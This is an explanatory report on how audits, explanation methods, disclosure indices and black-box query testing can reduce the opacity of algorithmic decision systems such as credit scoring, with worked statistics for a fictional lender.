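# Transparency techniques for opaque algorithms: audits, explanations, cryptographic proofs and their limits

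## What makes an automated decision opaque, and who needs to see what?

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, together with its data, its thresholds and the human steps around it. Banks use such systems to score borrowers, tax authorities to choose whom to inspect, employers to screen job applicants, and online platforms to rank posts. The organisation that builds or runs a system is its provider. Outsiders can rarely see how these systems reach their results, which researchers call opacity.

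Several kinds of technique are meant to reduce opacity. Auditors (regulators, hired firms, researchers or journalists) test a system to answer a stated question, such as whether it turns down more women than men. Explanation methods give an account of a single decision. Cryptographic methods let a provider prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Some researchers have also tried to measure opacity itself. How much these methods help depends on where the opacity comes from and who wants to understand the system.

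### From data to decision

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) divides automated decision-making into three phases: collecting data, building a model from them, and using the model. In lending, the data are records of past loans, including whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that fits those cases. A decision-tree algorithm, for example, splits past borrowers on whichever attribute best separates those who repaid from those who did not, then repeats this within each subset. The finished model uses a new applicant's details to produce a prediction, often a score. Before the prediction affects the applicant, the provider must choose the threshold score that separates approval from refusal and decide how far staff may check or overrule the result.

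Problems can arise at any of these points. If loan officers once turned away good borrowers from some group, the model learns from records that reflect their prejudice. An applicant's neighbourhood can indicate their race, so deleting race from the data may change little.

Each year, 10,000 people apply to a fictional lender for a loan. The lender scores each applicant with a model it keeps secret and approves everyone with 60 points or more. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B. The lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

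The difference between those two shares is the demographic parity gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define it as the distance between a model's average outputs for two groups, which in simplified notation is

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for applicant $x$, $a$ marks the group and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and each average is simply an approval rate. The lender's gap is |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

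The gap in approval rates depends on the whole system in use, including the lender's threshold as well as the model. If the lender lowered the threshold until everyone passed, the gap would vanish without any change to the model. Because the gap is an average over many decisions, a refused applicant from group B learns nothing about it from the refusal. A gap of ten points also doesn't prove discrimination. Group B may have more unpaid debts on average, or the model may reproduce the decisions of prejudiced loan officers. Both could produce the same gap, so someone has to look further inside the system to tell them apart.

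### Three sources of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning. Most writers on the subject start from this distinction.

The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. A Wisconsin judge cited its scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison (Chesterman, 2020, *Through A Glass, Darkly*). Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how the program had arrived at them, because the company that makes it treats the algorithm as a trade secret. The program is an ordinary statistical model, and Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that anyone with statistical training could assess it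 if given access. A court could therefore open the program to scrutiny by ordering the company to disclose it.

Orders of that kind can be narrow, though. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims against SCHUFA, the credit bureau whose scores German banks and shops consult. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges refused to let the bureau withhold its whole method as a trade secret and sent the cases back to Dresden for rehearing. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reads the same ruling as a win for the bureau, because people can demand details only under certain conditions, above all that a company relied decisively on the score.

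Lack of skill is a different problem. Suppose the lender's model were a single decision tree and the lender posted the file on its website. A programmer could trace any application through the tree, but most applicants could not, and no court order would change that. They would need training or help from someone who already has it. Chesterman points out that judges and governments have long called in experts on complicated matters, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends better teaching of computational thinking and independent experts to advise the people affected.

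Now suppose the lender replaces its tree with several hundred trees, each grown on a different random sample of past loans, and lets them vote. This is a common way to gain accuracy. Each tree is still readable, but no single tree is the reason for a refusal. Neural networks are worse. One can print out all the weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and still not know how much income or age contributed to the result. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an essay on AI in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch", after Burrell's remark that optimisation over many dimensions does not fit "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that its programmers could not explain.

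Removing this sort of opacity takes a technique; a court order or training in statistics is not enough. One option is a method that recovers an explanation afterwards. The other is to use only models that people can read from the outset, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Chesterman adds that a society may also accept some unexplained decisions, or bar machines from making them.

The sources of opacity in this list overlap. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a model can have too many connections for even people with every relevant skill to understand, so an apparent lack of training may be a problem of size. A system can also be opaque for several reasons at once. If a judge ordered the lender to hand over a secret neural network, the applicant would receive a very long list of numbers and still not be able to tell how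 the decision was made.

### The case that no system is inscrutable

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that talk of black boxes concedes far too much. Somebody judged each of these systems fit for a purpose before deploying it, and outsiders can ask for that person's grounds. They can ask what the designers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result, which Kroll calls intensional understanding. They can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and later effects, which Kroll calls extensional understanding. Neither requires tracing a calculation through the model. Aviation systems are also complex, yet they come with firm safety guarantees. On this account, opacity reflects the power of those who control a system over those it affects, and a controller who deploys a system that nobody can account for has committed malpractice.

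This standard demands a lot of the lender, which would have to explain why it set the cutoff at 60 points, what exactly the model learned to predict, and how many approved borrowers in each group went on to default. The lender can answer these questions about a neural network as readily as about a decision tree. But the answers would not tell an applicant who scored 57 what lost them the other three points. Kroll argues that a right to individual explanations gives people no real understanding and draws attention away from group effects such as discrimination. That seems too dismissive, because an applicant who learns that a bill recorded as unpaid counted against them can show that they paid it.

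So Kroll and Burrell disagree less than it first seems. Burrell describes how much of the machine's inner workings a reader can follow, while Kroll describes what its owner must know to justify using it. Kroll also grants that records of the design process rarely reach the people who need them for review, so secrecy remains a problem.

### Seeing is not the same as holding to account

Transparency means only that outsiders can get information about a system. Accountability, under the definition Rost adopts from the political scientist Mark Bovens, has three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct in question, a competent body can require the responsible party to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices that use machine learning meets all three, in Rost's assessment, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before sale,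 holds advisory hearings and can order recalls. COMPAS does poorly on the first two because trade secrecy keeps outsiders from getting the information, and no forum exists in which the company or the courts that use the program must answer for its errors.

Publishing more would fix only the first of those defects. Kroll warns that a system can stay opaque in practice even when all the relevant data are available, because the authorities fail to act on them. Kroll also considers releasing source code neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. Code does not record why its programmers chose one goal over another, and there are mathematical limits to what anyone can deduce from reading a program.

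Any call for transparency therefore has to state what the provider should disclose and to whom, as de Laat insists. The lender should disclose quite different things to different audiences.

| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | Whether to correct an error, contest the decision or apply again | Their own data as the lender holds them, the reasons for the score, and what would have changed the result |
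| The regulator | Whether the system breaks a rule across all 10,000 applications | Decisions and repayments by group, the training data, the model, the lender's own tests |
| The court | Whether this decision was lawful | Reasons that a judge can check against the law and the facts, and assurance that the model in evidence is the one that scored the applicant |
| The public | Whether lenders should use such a system at all, and on what terms | The fact that it exists, its purpose, the kinds of information it uses, and its results overall |

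Courts have the strictest requirements for reasons. Chesterman contrasts them with medicine, where regulators will approve a drug on good trial results even if nobody knows exactly how it works. A legal decision has to rest on an assessment of the individual case. Appeal judges look for mistakes in the lower court's reasons, and even an accurate forecast gives no reasons for them to examine.

Information that satisfies one audience may be useless to another. The regulator's files would overwhelm the applicant, while a perfect explanation of one refusal would not reveal the ten-point gap. Even for a single audience, disclosure can leave out what matters. In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score built from twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that people can add up themselves. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) quotes a person from Bavaria whose rating had fallen to "good" with no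 change in their finances that they could see, and who called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Adding up the points shows how SCHUFA reached the total, but not why each criterion should carry the points it does.

### Objections to full disclosure

Why not publish everything? De Laat starts from that position and gives it up under the weight of several objections.

Publishing training data threatens privacy, because the data describe real people and brokers can copy and resell them once they are public. Removing names may not be enough, since what a dataset reveals depends on the methods and additional data that someone later applies to it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats this difficulty as a form of opacity in its own right. De Laat proposes letting each person inspect their own entries and reserving whole datasets for oversight bodies, which should have the power to demand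 them.

The objection that people will game a model once they know how it works is harder to answer. If would-be tax evaders learn that large gifts to charity attract an inspection, they will stop reporting gifts, and the model will lose its value. But the objection does not apply equally to every model. A hotel that learns that guests' ratings of cleanliness count will clean its rooms, and everyone gains. The danger comes from proxies, which merely correlate with what the model is meant to assess. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. It is easy to fool, and it is also a bad model, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The risk of gaming is therefore partly a reason to choose better inputs. De Laat mentions two other defences. One is to use only inputs that people cannot manipulate. The other is to train models that anticipate manipulation,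 which showed a modest benefit in early results on spam filters. Until such methods mature, de Laat would keep the full list of proxies from the public and give each affected person a report on the decision made about them.

Trade secrecy also keeps algorithms opaque. A provider that has paid for a better model does not want rivals to copy it, and hiding the source code does not fully protect it. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can reconstruct features of a model, or extract some of its training data, by sending it queries. Defenders of disclosure usually reply that open-source software makers publish their code and still prosper. De Laat accepts this argument in principle but finds that it does not persuade most companies, and settles for inspection by oversight boards that are bound to secrecy.

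SCHUFA publishes the criteria for its new score and still finds customers, so a credit scorer can evidently disclose a model's criteria without ruining the model. However, only about 25% of former users of its industry scores have adopted the new one, according to SCHUFA's page *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages.

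De Laat's compromise gives oversight bodies full access and gives the people affected explanations. It addresses each objection reasonably well, but the public has to trust an inspection that it cannot watch.

### Levels of access

Many arrangements fall between publishing everything and showing nothing, and auditors describe them by how much of the system they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the common vocabulary for these levels of access.

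With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. At the lender, this means submitting invented applications and noting which ones succeed. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and the intermediate values it computes. Grey-box access covers everything in between. For example, if the lender normally announces only "approved" or "declined", showing the auditor the score as well helps, because it distinguishes a refusal at 59 points from one at 12. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any test on the model but cannot copy it, which partly answers the trade-secret objection.

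Their remaining category, outside-the-box access, covers the material around the model, including training data, code, documentation and the provider's own test results. Without it, an auditor could study every weight in the lender's model and never learn why the lender chose 60 points or how often its staff overrule the score.

How much of a system people can examine tends to depend on whether they work for its provider. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that a provider's internal teams may have full white-box access, while external researchers are often limited to black-box testing of the deployed system.

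## Can opacity be measured?

A numerical measure of opacity would let a regulator set a limit and a lender compare two models before choosing one. Researchers have proposed several, but they measure very different things: the number of parts in a model, how well people can predict its output, the number of facts a company publishes, or the share of decisions the company can explain.

Suppose the fictional lender wants to replace its scoring model and has two candidates. One is a list of five rules, which staff read from the top until a rule settles the case:

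1. Refuse anyone with an unpaid bill on record.
2. Refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income.
3. Approve anyone who has held the same job for two years.
4. Approve anyone with savings worth three repayments.
5. Approve existing customers and refuse everyone else.

The other candidate is an ensemble of 500 decision trees that vote on each application. Each tree has eight leaves, the end points that determine its vote, and together the trees use 100 yes-or-no facts about the applicant.

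### Properties of the model

The simplest measure is size. The list has five inputs and five rules. The ensemble has 100 inputs and 4,000 leaves, each of which amounts to a small rule. Such counts are easy to make and hard to dispute, but they don't reflect what each part contains. If the lender changed the first rule to "refuse anyone with a credit bureau score below 70", the list would still have five rules, but one would now depend on another company's secret model.

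Size also doesn't capture interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. An analyst can measure these by fitting the best purely additive approximation to the model, in which every input contributes a fixed amount, and calculating how much of the model's variation it leaves unexplained. The five conditions in the list allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers, and the list approves seven of them. If all 32 are equally likely, the additive approximation leaves 42% of the variation unexplained, mostly because an unpaid bill overrides everything in the applicant's favour. A scorecard that adds up points for 100 inputs has no interactions in its score, so by this measure it is simpler than the list, even though it has twenty times as many inputs.

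In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measure how hard it is for a computer to answer three "why" questions about a type of model. For example, a model might assess a loan applicant who has an unpaid bill, affordable repayments and a steady job, but no savings and no history with the lender.

- **Minimum change:** how few facts would have to differ for the result to flip? For this applicant the answer is one, the unpaid bill.
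- **Sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the result, whatever the others are? Again it is the unpaid bill.
- **Counting completions:** with some facts fixed, how many of the possible applicants would the model approve? With an unpaid bill it approves none of the 16 remaining combinations, and without one it approves seven.

Anyone can answer these questions for the list by writing out all 32 combinations. The ensemble's 100 inputs allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, so a computer needs a shortcut, and the mathematical question is whether one exists. Barceló and colleagues settled this for single trees, linear models (which add up weighted inputs) and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) did the same for ensembles.

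| Question | Single tree | Linear model | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which computers can usually manage. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed answer can take too long. #P-complete problems are the counting counterpart of NP-complete ones.

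The lender's list is a lopsided tree, so the first column applies to it, and every question is harder to answer for the ensemble. Bassan and colleagues prove that the questions stay hard for an ensemble even when every tree has a small fixed size. Using fewer trees makes most of the questions easier, because an algorithm can go through the combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with eight leaves each give 8³ = 512 combinations, while five hundred such trees give 8⁵⁰⁰, a number with 452 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise builders who care about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

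These are worst-case results, and a particular ensemble may be much easier to handle. They also describe families of models, so a tree with a million leaves is classed with the lender's list. The ranking depends on the question, too, since sufficient reasons are easier to compute for linear models than for trees, but counting is harder. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge all this and do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, because theirs is based on computing time and most others refer to people.

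### Tests on people

Another approach is to show people a model and see what they can do with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an influential early study, reports four online experiments with 3,800 participants. They estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model, which used two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Some could read the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

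The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Before seeing each prediction, they guessed what the model would predict, and people who could see how the two-input model worked guessed best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The experimenters also deliberately included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars to its predicted price, which was far too high. People who could read the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth.

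The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers kept people from noticing the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, except among those who also saw a warning about the unusual combination of rooms.

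So the same model can do well or badly depending on the task. The two-input model with visible weights was the easiest to predict, yet its users were worse at catching a bad mistake than users of a black box. The lender's staff would have to both predict the model and catch its mistakes. However, the experiments tested laypeople using linear models, and the results may differ for trained loan officers using a rule list.

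Correctly predicting an algorithm's output does not prove that someone understands its rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting was meant to mark the part of each chart that had decided its class. It matched the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new charts.

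Participants predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even perfect highlighting helped only some people predict well above chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, which ordinary users cannot check.

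Explanations can make even experienced reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, on credit, health, income and fraud data. The reviewers saw either no explanation or one of eight variants of a method that gives each input a share of the score. No variant made their decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half.

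Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores for explanations could replace tests on people. The scores included sparsity, which is high when an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, and an estimate of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Neither score predicted how clear people found an explanation, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

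In most of these tests, people predict or judge a result. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants see an explanation in the form of rules or weights and also try to change the output by altering the inputs. This task is closer to the problem of a refused applicant, who already knows the output and wants a different one.

### Disclosure scores

Opacity can also mean that a company does not publish much. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this for developers of foundation models, large general-purpose models that other products run on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model (such as the sources of its training data), the model itself and its tests, and how people use it after release.

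The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies publish nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or the steps they take to reduce them.

Scores fell after 2024 partly because the method changed. The 2025 team rewrote the indicators and added companies, and the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), states that the team set a higher standard for several indicators. The rise in 2024 also owed much to a new procedure in which companies submitted their own reports. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025, although it still scored 66.

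A disclosure score measures a company's conduct, which can differ greatly from how accessible its model is. Anyone can download the weights of the flagship models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which gives white-box access, but the three companies average 30 because they publish so little else. Wan and colleagues also find that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

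An index for the lender might cover ten items: the system's purpose, its training data, its inputs, the model, the approval threshold, error rates, results by group, the role of staff, changes to the system and the route for complaints. The lender would score zero if it used the five rules and kept all ten items secret, and nine if it used the 500 trees and published everything except the trees.

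### Explainability debt

A company can also monitor its own ability to give explanations. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, calls the shortfall "explainability debt": the share of sampled decisions whose best available explanation falls below a standard that the company has set. In simplified notation, the quality of an explanation is

$$Q = 0.5\,C + 0.3\,A + 0.2\,S$$

where $C$ reflects how much of the prediction the eight most influential inputs account for, $A$ how far two explanation methods agree on which inputs matter most, and $S$ how stable the explanations for similar decisions are from week to week.

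Suppose one of the ensemble's refusals has $C$ = 0.9, $A$ = 0.4 and $S$ = 0.8. Then $Q$ = 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.73, which is below Pathak's threshold of 0.75, so the refusal counts as debt. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.70, it would remove the debt without telling the applicant anything more.

Pathak applied the framework to a bank-fraud detector that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Over a year, the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the detector's accuracy stayed at about 98%. Transactions above $10,000 accounted for 78% of the debt. Explanations can therefore deteriorate while accuracy holds steady, and ordinary performance monitoring would miss the change.

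The figures are unreliable, though. Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week, which would have added about 0.41 over the year, but it rose by only 0.12. The paper describes a breach of the 0.25 limit on the day of an audit, even though the score that day was 0.23. Because 40% of each weekly sample came from large transactions, 0.23 is not the share of all decisions that lacked a good explanation. The formula also has a weakness, because two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

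### Do the measures agree?

| Measure | Five-rule list | 500-tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 inputs, 5 rules | 100 inputs, 4,000 leaves |
| Interactions | An additive approximation misses 42% | Depends on the trees, and could be lower |
| "Why" questions | Anyone can answer them by hand | No known method is fast in every case |
| Predicting the output | Takes at most five questions | Means following 500 trees and counting votes |
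| Spotting mistakes | Untested; visible weights hindered laypeople in three of the four apartment experiments | Untested |
| Disclosure score | 0 out of 10 if the lender keeps it secret | 9 out of 10 if the lender publishes all but the trees |
| Explainability debt | None, as the rule that applied is the explanation | Depends on the lender's threshold |

The list does better on size, "why" questions, prediction and debt, so it is the more readable model. But the lender that uses it isn't necessarily more transparent, because the disclosure score can put the two in the opposite order. Averaging the rows into one figure would hide such conflicts, so a regulator who wants to limit opacity has to specify who should be able to do what with the system, and test whether they can.

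A good result also doesn't guarantee that anyone can contest a decision. Suppose the lender adopts the list, publishes it in full, and then refuses an applicant because of a bill they paid months ago. The applicant can see which rule applied, but to get the decision changed, they also need to see the lender's record and have someone with the power to correct it and a duty to reply. The measures barely cover any of this. An index can give a point for describing a complaints route, but that isn't evidence that complaints succeed.

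If the bill is unpaid but was for ten euros, the list contains no reason why it should outweigh a steady job. An applicant refused by the ensemble might fare better if the lender had to have a person reconsider the whole file. Even then, the results of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make the reviewer more confident in the original refusal without making the review more accurate.

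### Errors as a reason to demand disclosure

Another way to decide when a provider should reveal more is to look at the mistakes its system makes, as Cofone and Strandburg do in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others can serve their own interests unobserved. Cofone and Strandburg argue that providers are in this position towards the public, and that warnings that disclosure would enable gaming or expose trade secrets can conceal bias, inefficiency or lack of effort.

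They treat a strong disparity between social groups or an imbalance between types of error as a sign of trouble. For example, a lender loses money whenever a borrower defaults but hardly notices when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so it may tolerate many wrongful refusals.

Suppose the lender refuses 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 25 of every 100 in group B. Under the proposal, a gap that large would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender would have to rebut. Cofone and Strandburg allow for disclosure in stages, in part, through an intermediary or only to certain audiences. They think providers can usually reveal the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices without helping rivals or cheats.

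The trigger works the same way for the list and the ensemble, since nobody has to understand either model to count its errors. It also puts the burden on the party that has the information. Errors are hard to count in lending, however, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay, or it could check how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. A lender that wants to avoid the presumption has little reason to do either, so a regulator would have to order it to collect the figures.

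## What can outsiders learn by testing inputs and outputs?

An auditor who cannot see inside a lender's model can still submit applications and count the approvals. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, traces this method to government economists who looked for racial discrimination in housing. Bandy reviewed 62 later studies that tested algorithms used on the public, such as search engines, advertising systems and face-analysis software.

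### The steps of an audit

Suppose a regulator suspects that the fictional lender favours group A. The regulator first has to turn the suspicion into a measurable question, such as "By how many percentage points do the two groups' approval rates differ?" It should choose the measure before collecting any data. Bandy warns that auditors can almost always find some measure by which a system looks unfair, and that companies can just as easily find one by which it looks fair.

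The regulator could then draw realistic applications from each group and compare the approval rates, which estimates the demographic parity gap. Or it could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's group, which tests whether group membership itself changes a decision. These tests can give different results. If the lender ignores group membership but takes points off for certain neighbourhoods, the realistic applications will reveal the ten-point gap. The pairs will miss it, because both applicants in a pair live in the same neighbourhood and will get the same decision.

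Some audits need a standard from outside the system. One study in Bandy's review tested whether Google's image search showed too few women in various occupations by comparing the results with official US labour statistics.

To estimate the gap among real applicants, the regulator needs test applications that resemble real ones. If it invents applicants for group B who are poorer than the people who actually apply, it will overstate the gap. Past applications are a safer source. The regulator submits a random sample of them from each group and records every application with its result. It also records the date, since the lender may change its model during the test. It then calculates the gap and how much chance alone could have affected it.

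### Ways of collecting the data

Bandy sorts the 62 studies with a taxonomy by Sandvig and colleagues, who distinguished five designs. A few studies used more than one.

The most common method, used in 30 studies, is the direct scrape, in which researchers systematically query a website or its programming interface and save the answers. In 2013 Sweeney searched Google for 2,184 names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. Scraping is cheap and works well when everyone who sends the same query gets the same answer. But the researcher doesn't vary anything about the user, so a scrape mostly describes what a system does.

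When an algorithm's output depends on the user, researchers can test it with "sock puppets", which are programs that impersonate users through fake accounts. Twelve studies did this. Asplund and colleagues (2020) gave some puppets the profile of a white user and others that of an African American user. The first group was shown more housing advertisements, and the second was shown more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Because the researchers controlled everything about the accounts, they could attribute the difference to the profiles. The weakness of this method is that a program may not behave much like the person it imitates.

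In the taxonomy, an impersonating account that affects real people is a "carrier puppet". Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) bought advertisements for careers in science and technology without targeting either gender. On Facebook, the advertisements reached fewer women than men. Only three studies used this design, which is useful when an algorithm's behaviour appears only with real users but can disrupt the system under test.

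In crowdsourced audits, of which there were 16, researchers hire or recruit real users to run set queries from their own accounts or hand over what a platform has already shown them. These users' accounts have real histories, which are hard to fake, and the users know things that the researcher doesn't. When Venkatadri and colleagues (2019) showed 183 people what data brokers had recorded about them, the participants rated 40% of the entries "not at all accurate", and some people listed as corporate executives were unemployed. The main risk is that volunteers differ from typical users. If the regulator asked the lender's customers to send in their decision letters, people with a grievance would probably be the first to reply.

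The remaining four studies were code audits, which require access to the program itself.

None of these designs suits the lender well. Its decisions are not on a public page to scrape, an invented person has no credit history, and each hired tester can supply only one genuine application. The regulator might do better to order the lender to run a batch of test applications through its live model, but the lender would then know which applications were tests.

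### How many queries are enough?

Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the approval rates among the $n_1$ applications from group A and the $n_0$ from group B. The estimated gap is $p_1 - p_0$. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

The estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the regulator repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

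With 200 applications from each group and approval rates of 60% and 50%, the standard error is √(0.24/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.0495, or about five points. The regulator would report a gap of 10 points, plus or minus 9.7.

| Applications per group | Margin of error | Range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ± 30.7 points | −20.7 to 40.7 |
| 200 | ± 9.7 points | 0.3 to 19.7 |
| 2,000 | ± 3.1 points | 6.9 to 13.1 |
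| 18,800 | ± 1.0 point | 9.0 to 11.0 |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many applications make the interval only about three times narrower. With 200 applications per group, the interval just excludes zero, but another sample might have given a gap of eight points and an interval that included zero. If the true gap is ten points, an audit of this size will fail to distinguish it from zero almost half the time. With 2,000 applications per group, that would practically never happen.

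Many audits leave this step out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the common practice of calculating a single figure and comparing it with a fixed limit. One such limit is the American four-fifths rule, under which an employer should select people from every group at a rate of at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender would pass, since 50% is 83% of 60%. But with 200 applications per group, about one audit in three would find a ratio below 80% by chance.

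The problem gets worse when auditors divide people by several characteristics at once, such as race, sex and age. These divisions matter because a system may treat older women in group B badly while treating the group as a whole quite well. But if only 20 such women apply, the regulator can't detect a gap of ten points. Ferrara proposes using a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and calculating the smallest disparity that a group of a given size could reveal. An auditor can then report that there were too few people to tell, rather than that the system is fair.

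### Choosing each query in the light of the last

Random sampling uses no knowledge of the model. An auditor who knows the model's form may need far fewer queries. Suppose the lender considered only whether an applicant's income was above a secret threshold, somewhere between zero and €100,000. The auditor could submit an application with an income of €50,000, then try €25,000 if the lender approved it or €75,000 if not. Ten such queries would locate the threshold to within about €100. If the auditor also knew how incomes were distributed in each group, they could calculate the gap almost exactly.

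In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) turn this idea into a general method. The auditor begins with the set of all models that the lender might be using. Each answer rules out the models that would have produced a different one. The auditor works out the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models, and stops once these differ by no more than $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. The midpoint is then within $\epsilon$ of the true gap.

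The number of queries this takes in the worst case is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the gaps in } V \text{ differ by at most } 2\epsilon\\[4pt] 1+\min_x\max_y\,\mathrm{Cost}(V_{x,y}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $V$ is the set of remaining models and $V_{x,y}$ is what is left of it after application $x$ gets answer $y$. The auditor picks the application that leaves the least work even if the least helpful answer comes back. Finding that application is computationally intractable in general, so Yan and Zhang also provide a randomised algorithm that runs faster and needs somewhat more queries.

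The savings depend on the model. For linear models whose inputs follow a normal distribution in each group, the number of queries grows roughly with the number of inputs $d$ or with $1/\epsilon^2$, whichever is smaller. A scorecard with 20 inputs would take several hundred queries per group to get within three points, compared with about 2,000 for random sampling. But the adaptive method varies one input at a time, and some of its queries would describe people who could not exist. Yan and Zhang also prove that for very flexible families of models, in some cases no strategy does much better than random sampling. An auditor testing a model made of 500 voting trees with 100 inputs should therefore not count on a saving.

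Adaptive queries also help when the lender changes its model after the audit. The new model could give the same answers to every application the auditor sent and different answers to the rest. If the auditor has tested half of all possible applicants in group B, a sufficiently flexible model could change the results for the other half and move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. A random sample can estimate the current gap accurately without ruling this out. Yan and Zhang's method does rule it out, provided the new model belongs to the same known family, because the auditor keeps querying until every model in that family that fits the answers has nearly the same gap. This guarantee can require far more queries than the estimate alone.

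They tried the method on two small datasets, one of defendants and one of students, with between 20 and 120 queries. It left less room for later manipulation than random sampling at every number of queries tried. Either this method or an older adaptive one generally gave more accurate estimates than random sampling, but neither of the two was consistently better.

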